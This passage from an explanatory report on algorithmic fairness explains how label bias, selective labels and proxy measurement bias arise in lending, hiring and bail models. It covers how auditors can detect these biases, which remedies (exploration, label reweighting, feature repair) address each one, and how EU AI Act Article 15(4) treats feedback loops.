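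Hiding race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model cut B's share of interviews from 24 to 14 per cent, still above the recruiters' 9.4 per cent. The model could no longer favour applicants for exploration because they belonged to a small group, and it instead selected more Asian applicants with unusual education or work histories. In another test, Li and colleagues kept the conventional model and required its choices to match the mix of applicants. Its hire rate fell to about 10 per cent, no better than the recruiters'. They attribute the fall to timing, because the rule made the model choose about one member of B from every 100 applications, whether that batch contained several strong candidates or none.

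### How much of this follows one system over time

None of the four studies in the table follows a deployed model through several rounds of decisions and measures how those decisions change the gap between groups.

| Study | What it uses to check the records | What it shows | What it covers over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obermeyer and colleagues | Chronic conditions in medical records | Label bias | Scores from three years, with no test of a loop |
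| Blattner and Nelson | Default on other loans | Proxy measurement bias, with selective labels | Files from 2009 to 2017; proposes a loop |
| Li and colleagues | Weighted interview results | Selective labels | About 400 replayed rounds, then simulations |
| Kambara and Luce | Corrected credit-bureau data | How many people have no usable file | Two snapshots ten years apart |

The evidence therefore combines real measurements of one round with simulations of change over repeated rounds, much as Rambachan and Roth's stop-and-frisk exercise combined real searches with simulated prejudice. The measurements show that the starting errors exist and can be large. They don't show how much those errors change from one round to the next. Blattner and Nelson, for instance, measure how noisy B's scores are, but not how fast that noise shrinks when a lender approves more people.

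It is also unclear how often firms retrain models on the people those models selected. Li and colleagues report that firms commonly train a hiring model once and then keep using it unchanged. Such a model repeats its errors without adding to them, at least until a model trained on its selections replaces it. Algorithms also rarely make the final hiring decision, so people may soften or reinforce a model's recommendations. In a 2020 industry survey that Li and colleagues cite, 41 per cent of US firms used algorithms to predict which workers would suit a job, but that figure doesn't show how many of them retrain their models.

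The most direct evidence that one period's selections affect the next comes from human hiring. Li and colleagues cite Miller (2017), who found that temporary affirmative action led to lasting increases in minority representation, and Whatley (1990), who found something similar when firms began to integrate after the First World War. Several of the models described earlier predict that a temporary intervention can have a lasting effect. The effect could mean that employers learned to judge B's applicants better, or that more members of B trained and applied once they saw that they had a chance. These two explanations call for different remedies.

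## How can an auditor tell which bias is present and whether a gap is growing?

An auditor usually starts with the organisation's own records. The three-band lender's records can hide a real gap or suggest one that doesn't exist, and different faults can produce the same figures. When the lender's old labels for group B are wrong and its new ones are right, it approves the middle and top bands of A but only the top band of B, although 60 per cent of each group would repay.

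### Checks that a biased lender passes

The simplest check covers only the people who got loans. As explained earlier, it always shows a true positive rate of 100 per cent in both groups. The auditor could compare repayment rates instead. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this doesn't work either, using Bayes' rule:

$$\text{repayment rate among the approved} = \frac{\text{true repayment rate} \times \text{true positive rate}}{\text{selection rate}}$$

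For A this is 0.60 × 0.78 / 0.67, or 70 per cent. For B it is 0.60 × 0.44 / 0.33, or 80 per cent. The groups are equally creditworthy, but B's borrowers repay more often because the lender approved only the best of them. Conversely, if the lender approved only the top band of each group, both sets of borrowers would repay at 80 per cent, even if B had far more people in its bottom band. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a model trained to close the gap among approved people can learn to pick borrowers with similar results, which masks the gap in the wider population.

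When the auditor has a recorded outcome for everybody, as in the lender's earliest files, a common test is calibration by group, or *sufficiency*, which checks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. This test cannot detect label bias if the auditor uses the biased labels. The lender gives B's middle band a score of 48 per cent, and its files record 48 per cent of that band as having repaid, so the score looks right. But 60 per cent actually repaid, the same as in A's middle band, which has a score of 60 per cent.

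Mhasawade and colleagues show that trying to pass this test can widen a disparity. They used 48,784 patient-years of synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues released with their hospital study. A model that predicted spending without using race failed the test in opposite directions. At the same score, Black patients (group B) spent less than white patients (group A) but had more chronic conditions. An auditor with only the spending data would conclude that the scores were too high for B. Adding race to the model equalized spending at the 55th percentile but widened the gap in chronic conditions.

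### What happens when the auditor fills in the missing outcomes

An auditor who wants to cover the refused applicants can use real outcomes for borrowers and the model's predictions for everyone else. Valdrighi and colleagues work out exactly how far this misleads. Let $\Delta$ be B's true repayment rate minus A's, and $\tilde{\Delta}$ the difference the auditor calculates. Let $r$ be the share of a group that the lender rejects, and $\epsilon$ the average prediction minus the true repayment rate among those rejected people. Then

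$$\tilde{\Delta} = \Delta + (r_B\,\epsilon_B - r_A\,\epsilon_A)$$

In the three-band example, the lender's predictions for A's rejected band are correct, so $\epsilon_A$ is zero. The lender also rejects two of B's bands, which make up two-thirds of the group. It predicts repayment rates of 32 and 48 per cent for them, but the true rates are 40 and 60 per cent, so the predictions are 10 points too low on average. This lowers the estimated repayment rate for all of B by two-thirds of 10 points, or 6.7 points. The auditor therefore finds that B repays 6.7 points less often than A, when the true difference is zero.

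The same wrong predictions have other effects on other measures:

| Rates for A and B | Truth | Approved people only | Approved people plus predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who repay | 60%, 60% | 70%, 80% | 60%, 53% |
| Share of decisions that are correct | 67%, 60% | 70%, 80% | 67%, 67% |
| True positive rate | 78%, 44% | 100%, 100% | 78%, 50% |

With predictions filled in, the auditor sees a repayment gap that isn't there and misses the accuracy gap. The predictions count 20 of B's repayers as defaulters, so the lender's refusals look more justified than they were and the accuracy gap disappears. The same error shrinks the gap in true positive rates from 33 points to 28.

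An auditor can't tell from these figures which bias is present. Under the proxy measurement bias with two merged bands, a lender that judges B by A's rates predicts that 40 per cent of its 200 rejected members of B would repay, when 50 per cent would. The prediction error is again 10 points and the rejection rate is again two-thirds, so every number in the last column is the same. If that lender used B's own repayment rates, its predictions would be right on average and the auditor would get all three group figures right, even though the lender still could not tell the two merged bands apart.

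#### When a small observed gap is enough

Valdrighi and colleagues also give conditions under which an auditor can trust the result. Suppose the largest acceptable gap is 5 points. For repayment rates and accuracy, the true gap is within that limit if the observed gap and the prediction term, $r_B\epsilon_B - r_A\epsilon_A$, are each at most 2.5 points in size, because together they then add up to no more than 5. The condition for true positive rates is stricter and depends on the size of the prediction error relative to the group's estimated repayment rate.

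For accuracy, the three-band lender meets one of this test's two conditions because its observed gap is zero, but it fails the other because its prediction term is 6.7 points. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing them doesn't prove unfairness. For example, the repayment comparison fails both, although its true gap is zero.

Nobody knows the prediction error for people whose outcomes are missing. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from people the organisation accepted at any time in the past, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now rejects, and then add an allowance for chance. The allowance shrinks with more data and when the accepted and rejected people are more alike. When the conditions are based on these estimates, they require small errors in both groups, because an auditor can't count on two uncertain errors cancelling out.

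This estimate requires *overlap*, meaning that anyone who might be rejected now must have had some chance of acceptance at some point. It also requires true labels, which is the bigger problem here. The three-band lender once lent to everybody, so its old files include members of B's middle band. But 48 per cent of them are recorded as "repaid" and the model predicts 48 per cent, so the estimated error is zero. Setting aside the allowance for chance, the lender would pass the accuracy test. The framework deals with selective labels, and an auditor who applies it to data with label bias can certify biased predictions as accurate.

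Valdrighi and colleagues turned the conditions into an algorithm called SELLF. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, with two added penalties. One applies when the observed gap exceeds half the permitted gap, and the other grows as the accepted and rejected populations become less alike. In a simulated lending market where scores rose after repayment and fell after default, SELLF kept the gap in true positive rates to 3 points. The gap was 38 points with an ordinary algorithm designed for profit and 5 points with a fairness algorithm given everyone's true outcome.

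The lender made less money with SELLF, which finished with 1,246 units, than with the ordinary algorithm, which finished with 1,625. Both totals appear to include the 1,000 units that every algorithm started with, in which case SELLF earned about 60 per cent less. In a school admissions simulation, no algorithm met the 5-point target, and SELLF's gap was 12 points, the same as that of the algorithm with full information. All the simulations recorded outcomes correctly, so they do not test the method under label bias.

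### Different faults, identical records

Even with complete records, an auditor may not be able to tell which bias is present. B's recorded repayment rates in the three bands are 32, 48 and 64 per cent. These could come from true rates of 40, 60 and 80 per cent, with a fifth of repayments wrongly recorded. They could equally be the true rates, lowered by historical bias, with no recording errors. Or the true rates could be 36, 54 and 72 per cent, with one repayment in nine wrongly recorded. The lender's records are the same in all three cases, but it should approve B's middle band in the first and refuse it in the other two.

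If the same share of repayments is recorded wrongly in every band, that share can't exceed 36 per cent, because a larger share would put the top band's true rate above 100 per cent. The middle band's true rate is therefore between 48 and 75 per cent. That range includes the 55 per cent cut-off, so it doesn't settle the decision.

*ProbLog4Fairness* describes the same problem in machine learning. Its method trains a model together with an explicit description of how the data became biased. If the method has to learn the model and the amount of label bias at the same time, several answers are equally good, and some of them are biased models. The amount of bias therefore has to come from background knowledge or from a small set of people for whom both the biased and the correct label exist. A rough figure may be enough, since in a test where the true error probability was 0.3, small mistakes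 in the assumed probability made little difference to the results.

An auditor can find some clues in the records by comparing group B with group A. The table assumes that the two groups would be alike without the bias and that the lender has outcomes for everyone.

| Fault | B's recorded scores | B's recorded repayment rate at a given score | B's rate at that score with accurate outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
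| Label bias | Same as A's | Lower than A's | Same as A's |
| Scores too low by a fixed amount | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Historical bias in the features | Lower | Same | Same |
| Historical bias in the outcome | Same | Lower | Lower |

If members of B repay more often than members of A with the same score, B's scores may be too low. But a prejudiced loan officer who approved only B's best applicants would produce the same pattern.

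The two biases can also cancel each other out in the data. Suppose the three-band lender has both, with B's scores one band too low and a fifth of B's repayments recorded as defaults. The low scores raise B's true repayment rates in the recorded bottom and middle bands to 50 and 80 per cent, but the wrong labels reduce the recorded rates to 40 and 64 per cent, close to A's 40 and 60. An auditor would see that B had lower scores but repaid about as often as A at each score, and would probably conclude that the lender's data were sound and the difference in scores was real.

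### Where outside information can come from

#### A second measure of the outcome

To detect label bias, an auditor needs a second record of people's outcomes, such as the chronic conditions in the hospital study. A lender's auditor could check recorded defaults against borrowers' bank statements. In the three-band lender's original data, 36 of the 156 defaults recorded for B (23 per cent) are really repayments. If B's low repayment rate were due to historical bias, the auditor would find no such errors.

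Mhasawade and colleagues show that if the model's scores fail the sufficiency test against a second measure, they also fail against the true outcome, provided the measure is a consequence of that outcome and has the same relationship to it in both groups. A pass is weaker evidence, because noise in the measure can hide a real failure. In a simulation with 10,000 people, they found a larger violation with an accurate second measure than with a noisy one.

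If the second measure is instead a *cause* of the true outcome, as a missed payment in the first month might lead to a later default, the guarantees swap. A pass on the measure then implies a pass on the true outcome, but a failure may not carry over. In both cases the second measure must be free of label bias, and Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how to detect a biased label without at least one unbiased measure for comparison. The auditor has to use knowledge of how people produced the data to justify treating that measure as unbiased.

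The choice of label also affects which remedy appears to work. *ProbLog4Fairness* used data on 856 students, including their real exam results and guesses by people whom researchers had primed to underrate male students. Several standard fairness methods looked better when judged by the biased guesses than by the exam results.

#### Measuring the features again

To check for proxy measurement bias, the auditor can take a random sample from each group and measure the feature accurately, for example by comparing the salaries on file with payslips. If the recorded salaries are on average 200 a month too low for B but correct for A, B's data contains a shift. If the errors average out to zero in both groups but vary more in B, B's data contains extra noise. This check doesn't require outcomes, so it also works for refused applicants. It is harder when nobody can directly observe the quantity,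 such as ability to repay or skill. A second test of an applicant's skill, for example, may share the faults of the first.

Arnold and colleagues offer a check that needs outcomes but no new measurement of the features. They compare each input between groups *among people with the same true outcome*. Multiplying each difference by the weight the model gives that input, and adding up the results, gives the total gap in scores between equally risky people:

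$$\text{gap in scores} = \sum_k (\text{gap in input } k) \times (\text{weight on input } k)$$

This works exactly for models that add up weighted inputs, as many bail scores do. In the New York bail data, all 12 inputs differed between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and most of the differences raised Black defendants' scores.

The check shows which inputs cause the gap, but not whether they are wrong. If Black defendants have more prior convictions than equally risky white defendants, the court records may still be accurate. The problem may be earlier policing, or the use of convictions to measure risk. An auditor has to examine how the input was produced before deciding whether to correct the records or replace the input.

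#### Random approvals

Neither of these sources includes outcomes for people the organisation rejected. The most direct way to get those outcomes is to approve some of these people at random and see what happens. If the three-band lender approves a random sample of the members of B it now refuses and records the results correctly, it will find that half of them repay. It had predicted 40 per cent, so the auditor has measured the 10-point error in the formula above.

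As with the exploratory loans described earlier, the results for each band help the auditor tell wrong old labels from merged bands. But if the new labels repeat the old error, the lender records the 40 per cent it predicted, and the auditor finds nothing wrong.

#### Decision makers who differ in leniency

Random approvals cost money, and a court can't release defendants at random to improve its data. Arnold and colleagues use differences between judges instead. If a court assigns cases roughly at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some release a larger share. A judge who released everyone would reveal the misconduct rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so the researchers measure how the misconduct rate among released defendants changes as judges become more lenient, and extend that trend to a release rate of 100 per cent.

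Suppose the three-band lender randomly assigns applicants from B to two loan officers. One approves only the top band, and 80 per cent of those borrowers repay. The other approves the top two bands, and 70 per cent repay. Extending a straight line through these two rates to full approval gives an estimate of 60 per cent, which is the true repayment rate. If a fifth of repayments are wrongly recorded as defaults, the officers see rates of 64 and 56 per cent, and the estimate falls to 48 per cent. The method therefore corrects for selective labels but not for label bias.

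Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied this to 595,186 cases before 268 New York judges between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on released defendants, without using race, and set it to recommend release as often as the judges did (73 per cent). It recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The raw gap was 10.4 points, so about a quarter of it reflected differences in that potential.

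Most of the gap was among defendants who would go on to miss court or be rearrested. The estimates imply that the model would release about 65 per cent of the white defendants in this group and 49 per cent of the Black defendants. This is a gap in false positive rates, because releasing someone who then misses court or is rearrested counts as a false positive here. The gap in true positive rates was too small to distinguish from zero, so an auditor who checked only that measure could have missed the problem.

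An audit of released defendants alone would have put the gap 1.2 points lower, and Arnold and colleagues conclude that selective labels had little effect in this setting. That is reassuring for courts that release nearly three-quarters of defendants, but it is much weaker evidence about an employer like the one Li and colleagues studied, which rejected 95 per cent of applicants on their résumés.

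The same approach can measure bias in human decisions. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) found that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York came from judges treating defendants with the same misconduct potential differently by race. But all this work includes rearrest in the outcome, so if police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same behaviour, the estimates of misconduct potential include that label bias.

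The method also requires that judges affect the recorded outcome only through the decision to release, and that the line has the right shape beyond the most lenient judge. In the bail data, some judges released 85 per cent or more of defendants, so the line had to be extended only a short way. Arnold and colleagues suggest lending and hiring as further uses, but a bank that automates its decisions with one model and one cut-off lacks the variation in leniency that the audit needs, unless it keeps some human decisions or varies the cut-off at random.

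| Outside information | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Second outcome measure | Label bias | Outcomes of rejected people, unless it covers them |
| Features measured again | Proxy measurement bias | Errors in the labels |
| Random approvals | Prediction errors for rejected people | Label errors that new records repeat |
| Differences in leniency | Average outcomes for all applicants | Label errors that every decision maker's records share |

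### Is the gap growing?

An auditor can track a gap by measuring it each round, but the figure may change because of how it is measured. Suppose the three-band lender starts recording every refused applicant as a defaulter. After one round, its repayment estimates for A's bottom band and B's two lower bands halve. An auditor who uses these estimates as predictions would see A's repayment rate fall from 60 to 53 per cent and B's from 53 to 40. The apparent repayment gap would double from 6.7 to 13.3 points, although the same people would repay as before and the same bands would get loans.

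The selection-rate gap doesn't have this problem, because the auditor can calculate it without any outcomes. But it depends on who applies. If half of the 200 refused members of B give up, B's selection rate rises from 33 to 50 per cent and the gap with A falls from 33 to 17 points, even though the lender hasn't approved anyone it would have refused before. An auditor should therefore also track the number of applicants from each group, and apply each round's model to one fixed set of applicants to see whether the model itself has become stricter.

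Repeated outside measurements can also show which loop is at work. Refusals alone can make B's features more misleading, but they can't create wrong labels. If the difference between recorded and re-measured features grows each round while the share of wrong labels stays the same, a growing gap more likely comes from the features.

Small samples make it hard to detect a slowly growing gap. With accurate outcomes for 100 random applicants per group in each round and a repayment rate near 60 per cent, the measured change in the gap between two rounds is typically off by about 10 points through chance alone. A real increase of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 2,000 applicants per group, the typical error falls to about 2 points. Most lenders would find 2,000 random approvals from each group every quarter too expensive, so an auditor will usually need many rounds of data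 to establish a trend.

### What EU law will require

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must prevent biased outputs from feeding into the system's later inputs, or keep that risk as low as they can, and must deal with any loops that do arise.

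The rule does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744. The rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

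It is unclear how many lenders and employers Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act will cover. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) reads it as covering only systems that learn online, meaning they update themselves while in use. A bank that retrains its model offline every quarter might fall outside it, even though the feedback loop is the same. The paper suggests that Article 15(1), which requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, may cover such cases. Article 15(4) also concerns bias that arises when a system's own outputs are fed back into it. If clerks record B's late payments more harshly than A's, the error comes from the clerks, so it's unclear whether Article 15(4) would apply.

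The 2026 amendments also affect what an auditor can measure. A new Article 4a lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and for some systems it specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs. Organisations may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deleting it could make a long audit difficult, because an auditor checking whether a gap has returned ten rounds later needs to know who was in which group.

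## Which remedies work against which bias?

The three-band lender refuses B's middle band because it estimates a repayment rate of 48 per cent there, when the true rate is 60. It could lend to some people in that band to gather more data, or it could correct its labels or repair its features. Each remedy works against some faults but not others, and a few worsen faults they aren't meant to fix.

### Giving refused applicants a chance

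A lender with a fixed cut-off can stay wrong for as long as it operates. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, measure the value of a lending policy as

$$u(\pi) = E\big[\,\pi(x)\,\big(P(Y=1\mid x) - c\big)\,\big]$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the chance that the policy approves someone with file $x$, $P(Y=1\mid x)$ is the true chance of repayment and $c$ is the break-even rate. If the lender knew the true chances, a fixed cut-off at $c$ would be the best policy. But suppose it starts out too strict, and its updates never approve anyone the previous model would have refused. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that it then never reaches the best policy. Many learning methods behave this way, because they change a model only when it makes errors on its training data, and those data contain no refused applicants.

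An example using American credit scores illustrates a related problem. A new bank, which needs 70 per cent of its loans to be repaid, first lends only to people above some starting score. It then fits a model to the results and applies it to everyone. With a starting score of 650 or more, the resulting policy was close to worthless, however much data the bank collected. These policies also had equal selection rates across groups, so an auditor who checked only the selection-rate gap would have approved them.

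Real lenders use such cut-offs. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications to LendingClub, an American online lender, from 2012. About 46 per cent had a credit score below the lender's minimum of 660, and none of those applicants got a loan. Reweighting the loans LendingClub did make cannot show how the rejected applicants would have repaid.

The remedy is to give every applicant some chance of approval. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender can then get arbitrarily close to the best policy using only the results of its own loans, if it divides each result by the applicant's chance of approval. Suppose the three-band lender approves a random tenth of B's middle band. It makes 10 loans, and 6 are repaid. Counting each repayment ten times gives the correct figure of 60 repayments per 100 applicants.

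The estimate is right on average but not in every round. With 10 loans, there is a 37 per cent chance that five or fewer are repaid, and a lender that relied on that round alone would then refuse the whole band. Rateike and colleagues found this kind of instability in Kilbertus and colleagues' method, where the same person could get very different decisions at different times. Learning from all past rounds is steadier, but it also keeps any wrong labels from those rounds.

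### Exploring only near the cut-off

If the three-band lender makes 100 exploratory loans and splits them evenly between B's two refused bands, it loses 500. If it makes all of them in the middle band, it earns 500. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2021), in *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, therefore let the lender explore only down to a lower bound:

$$LB = F^{-1}\big(2F(\omega) - F(\theta)\big)$$

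Here $F(s)$ is the estimated share of a group's unqualified people who score below $s$, $\theta$ is the cut-off, and $\omega$ is a reference point that the lender chooses, such as the 60th percentile of unqualified people's scores. The formula sets $LB$ so that as many unqualified people score between $LB$ and $\omega$ as between $\omega$ and $\theta$. Suppose unqualified people score 600 on average with a standard deviation of 50, and the cut-off is at their 80th percentile, a score of 642. With $\omega$ at the 60th percentile, the lender explores down to the 40th, a score of 587. With $\omega$ at the 50th percentile, it explores down to the 20th, a score of 558.

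In each round, the lender does the following for each group:

1. It approves everyone above $\theta$, and approves people between $LB$ and $\theta$ with probability $\epsilon$.
2. It keeps the results of all the exploratory loans but only a random share $\epsilon$ of the others, so that people above the cut-off don't dominate the data.
3. It finds the median score of the unqualified people it saw between $LB$ and $\theta$, and moves $\omega$ there. It updates its estimate for qualified people in a similar way, then calculates a new cut-off and a new bound.

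Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the truth if each distribution has a single peak, $\epsilon$ never reaches zero, and the cut-off stays between the reference points for unqualified and qualified people. Without exploration, the estimated scores stay too high because the lender sees only people above the cut-off. The proof also assumes that the lender already knows each distribution except for one number, such as its average, which is a strong assumption for a group the lender has rarely lent to.

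In simulations by Yang and colleagues, deeper exploration led to more bad approvals but also faster learning and fewer wrongful refusals. Exploration with no bound made the fewest mistakes overall, but it did worst when mistakes counted for more the further the applicant was from the cut-off, which is closer to how a bank would count its losses. Learning can also be slow for a small group. When Yang and colleagues ran the method on the Adult census data, with non-white people as group B, the estimate for B's high earners was still wrong when the data ran out, because there were only 1,080 of them.

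If a fairness constraint lowers B's cut-off, fewer people fall between the bound and the cut-off, so the lender takes even longer to correct its estimates for B. However, more members of B get loans in the meantime.

#### Small loans and internships

A lender could also explore by offering smaller loans, and an employer by offering internships. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) add this option to their method in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*. But some people who would default on a full loan will repay a small one. If this happens with probability $\gamma$, the lender wrongly records a share $\gamma$ of the unqualified people as qualified.

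Suppose $\gamma$ is one half. Small loans to 100 people in B's middle band would produce 80 repayments instead of 60, and in the bottom band 70 instead of 40. A lender that assumed full loans would be repaid at these same rates would start making them to both bands, and would lose an average of 15 on each one in the bottom band. The lender has to know $\gamma$ to correct the figures.

Yang and colleagues prove that small loans slow the learning. They also prove that small loans cost less over two rounds if

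$$\Big(1-\frac{N_2}{N_1}\Big)\big(L_2^h\,\alpha^0 - L_1^h\,\alpha^1\big) \;\ge\; L_2^l\,(1-\gamma)\,\alpha^0$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of applicants in the two rounds, $\alpha^0$ and $\alpha^1$ the shares who are unqualified and qualified, $L_2^h$ and $L_2^l$ the losses on a bad full loan and a bad small one, and $L_1^h$ the loss from refusing a qualified person. If equal numbers apply in both rounds, the left side is zero, and the condition fails unless bad small loans cost nothing. The theorem therefore says little about a lender with a steady flow of applicants. Small loans may still be cheaper for such a lender, as they were in simulations with 500 applicants in each round. The paper also describes a high $\gamma$ as a sign that small loans are good at identifying unqualified people, which is the opposite of what its definition implies.

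#### What exploration needs from new records

Both methods assume that a loan reveals the true outcome, so neither can correct label errors that continue in the new records.

Both methods can work with inaccurate features, as long as the features are wrong in the same way in every round. Exploration finds the best policy based on those features, but it can't recover information they don't capture.

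Rateike and colleagues (2022) tried to address label errors that persist. Their method also learns from the files of refused applicants, training a neural network to compress each file into a few numbers that carry no information about the person's group. Decisions are then based on those numbers. In their tests, the method was more stable than the earlier one and produced fairer decisions. But it relies on the assumption that potential is equally distributed across groups, so where historical bias has changed the true outcomes, it would remove a real difference between groups.

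### Correcting the labels

A lender can correct for wrong labels without knowing which ones are wrong, if it is willing to assume how they went wrong. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, make two assumptions. The first is that the true labels satisfy some fairness condition, such as equal repayment rates in the two groups. The second is that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as they can be, given the amount of bias they show. With equal repayment rates as the condition, the true odds of repayment in B are then the recorded odds multiplied by one constant:

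$$\frac{p_B(x)}{1-p_B(x)} = w\,\frac{\hat{p}_B(x)}{1-\hat{p}_B(x)}$$

The lender leaves every label unchanged but gives B's recorded repayments $w$ times the weight of its recorded defaults. It raises $w$ until the model satisfies the fairness condition.

In the three-band lender's records, B's repayment rates are 32, 48 and 64 per cent. A weight of about 1.68 raises the average to A's 60 per cent and changes the estimates to 44, 61 and 75 per cent. The true rates are 40, 60 and 80 per cent. The lender now correctly approves the middle band and still correctly refuses the bottom one. The estimates are a little off because the lender's clerks lost a fixed share of repayments, which is a different error from the one the method assumes. With a cut-off of 78 per cent, the lender would wrongly refuse B's top band because of this difference.

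If B's true rates were 32, 48 and 64 per cent, the lender would make the same adjustment and lose an average of 7 on each loan to B's middle band.

Jiang and Nachum tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits after changing a random fifth of the training labels to "2". An ordinary model got 88.2 per cent of the true labels right, the reweighted model 96.2 per cent, and a model trained on the true labels 97.9 per cent. However, the method used the fact that 2s should make up a tenth of the pictures, and a lender rarely has such a figure for B.

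#### When a fairness constraint is enough

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, show that an ordinary fairness constraint can sometimes undo label bias completely. In their model, the best possible classifier accepts the same share of both groups and is wrong about a share $\eta$ of each. The training data mislabel a share $\nu$ of B's qualified people, and B makes up a share $r$ of the population. A lender that minimises its errors on these data, while requiring equal true positive rates, ends up with the best classifier if

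$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\,\big[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu) - \eta\big] > 0$$

If B is at most a quarter of the population and $\eta$ is below one third, this holds even when almost all of B's qualified people have the wrong label.

The constraint works because a lender that refuses all of B would also have to refuse all of A. For example, the three-band lender has to treat the two middle bands alike, so it approves both if B makes up less than about 42 per cent of the applicants.

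Blum and Stangl recommend equal true positive rates and reject demographic parity, but their counterexample to demographic parity involves missing records. If labels are wrong but no records are missing, the best classifier still selects equal shares of both groups, and demographic parity recovers that classifier under the same condition as equal true positive rates. This agrees with Liao and Naghizadeh's finding that demographic parity is robust to label bias.

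Reweighting works less well when records are also missing. Suppose 1,200 members of B apply and 300 are qualified. The lender's file is missing two-thirds of the unqualified applicants, and half of the qualified ones are mislabelled as unqualified. The file then has 600 people, 150 of them labelled qualified, so the share is still a quarter. If A's share is also a quarter, a lender that reweights B's labels to match it finds nothing to correct, though half of B's qualified applicants have the wrong label. Requiring equal true positive rates still works here. It stops working if the groups' true shares of qualified people differ, because Blum and Stangl's proof assumes they are the same.

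#### Later methods

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions, but a lender still needs to know something about the bias. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends Blum and Stangl's result to any distribution of applicants, provided that the best classifier is itself fair and isn't sensitive to small changes in the data. *ProbLog4Fairness* lets users specify how the bias arises. A lender might state that clerks sometimes record B's repayments as defaults, never do this to A, and make occasional random mistakes with everyone. *GFLC* (2025) describes several methods that correct individual labels. One of them, Fair-OBNC, is designed to bring the groups' rates of positive labels closer together, which would be a mistake where the rates truly differ. In May 2026, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* still described correction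 without true labels or knowledge of the bias as an unmet need.

A lender may not need to know the exact amount of bias. Of every 100 people in B's middle band, the records show 48 repayments and 52 defaults. The lender should approve the band if more than 7 of those defaults were really repayments. It could check this by investigating a sample of the recorded defaults. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) generalizes this calculation by working out how far a fairness measure could be from the truth at each possible probability of a wrong label.

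### Repairing the features

Re-measuring a feature with a better method works against both a constant shift and lost information, if the lender does it for every applicant. Re-measuring a sample is cheaper but shows only the general pattern of error. If payslips from a sample of B show that recorded salaries are 200 a month too low, the lender can add 200 to every salary in B. If the file has merged two bands, a sample can show that half the people in B's lowest recorded band belong one band higher, but it can't show which people outside the sample those are.

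Group-specific calibration can remove a constant shift without new measurements. The lender calculates each group's repayment rate at each recorded score, as in the earlier example with a spare band.

Calibration cannot restore lost information, because it gives the same estimate to everyone in a group with the same recorded score. It replaces each score $s$ in group B with a value $g_B(s)$. If $g_B$ always rises with $s$, B's applicants stay in the same order, so the lender is no better at telling the good risks among them from the bad. For the same reason, Blattner and Nelson's separate models for each group did little to solve the problem of thin credit files.

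Calibration also depends on correct labels, because it fits the estimates to the records. A correction can also become outdated. If clerks begin to record B's salaries accurately, a lender that still adds 200 will overrate B. Refusals can also change the size of the shift from round to round, so the lender has to recalibrate regularly.

The lender needs another input to recover lost information. In the simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's lender, noisier scores left B with an approval rate of 23 per cent, against 29 per cent for A. If the lender adds a second measure of creditworthiness for B, such as a record of rent payments, that is as noisy as the score but has unrelated errors, averaging the two halves the variance of the noise and raises B's approval rate to 26 per cent. The lender would need about five such measures in total to judge B as accurately as A. If both measures came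 from the same thin credit file, their errors would probably be correlated and the gain would be smaller.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Adding inputs can make a model worse at assessing risk if the labels are biased. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel examine models that predict arrests as a stand-in for crime. Suppose two people each have two past arrests. Police make an arrest for half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and for a quarter in the second's, so the arrests suggest about four past offences for the first person and eight for the second. Future offending is usually closer to the average than past offending, so suppose we expect five more offences from the first person and seven from the second. Those would lead to 2.5 and 1.75 arrests. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input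 will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, but a court that reads this as a prediction of crime will wrongly conclude that the first person is likely to commit more offences. A model without that input would rate them equally, which is closer to the truth.

The general rule is to leave out a feature if, among people alike on the other features, it is related to the recorded label in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome when the model's prediction is linear in that feature. If the labels contain only random noise unrelated to the features, extra features do not make predictions worse on average. The lender can check how the feature relates to the recorded label in its records, but has to make an assumption about how it relates to the true outcome unless it has data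 on some true outcomes.

They tested the idea on the synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues released with their hospital study. One model predicted next year's costs from 150 features, and a second predicted them from 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the second model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, and more Black patients.

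Better predictions do not always lead to better decisions. Under label bias, if the groups are equal in size, the three-band lender can halve the average squared error of its estimates by ignoring group membership. But it then also refuses A's middle band, as the single-round example showed.

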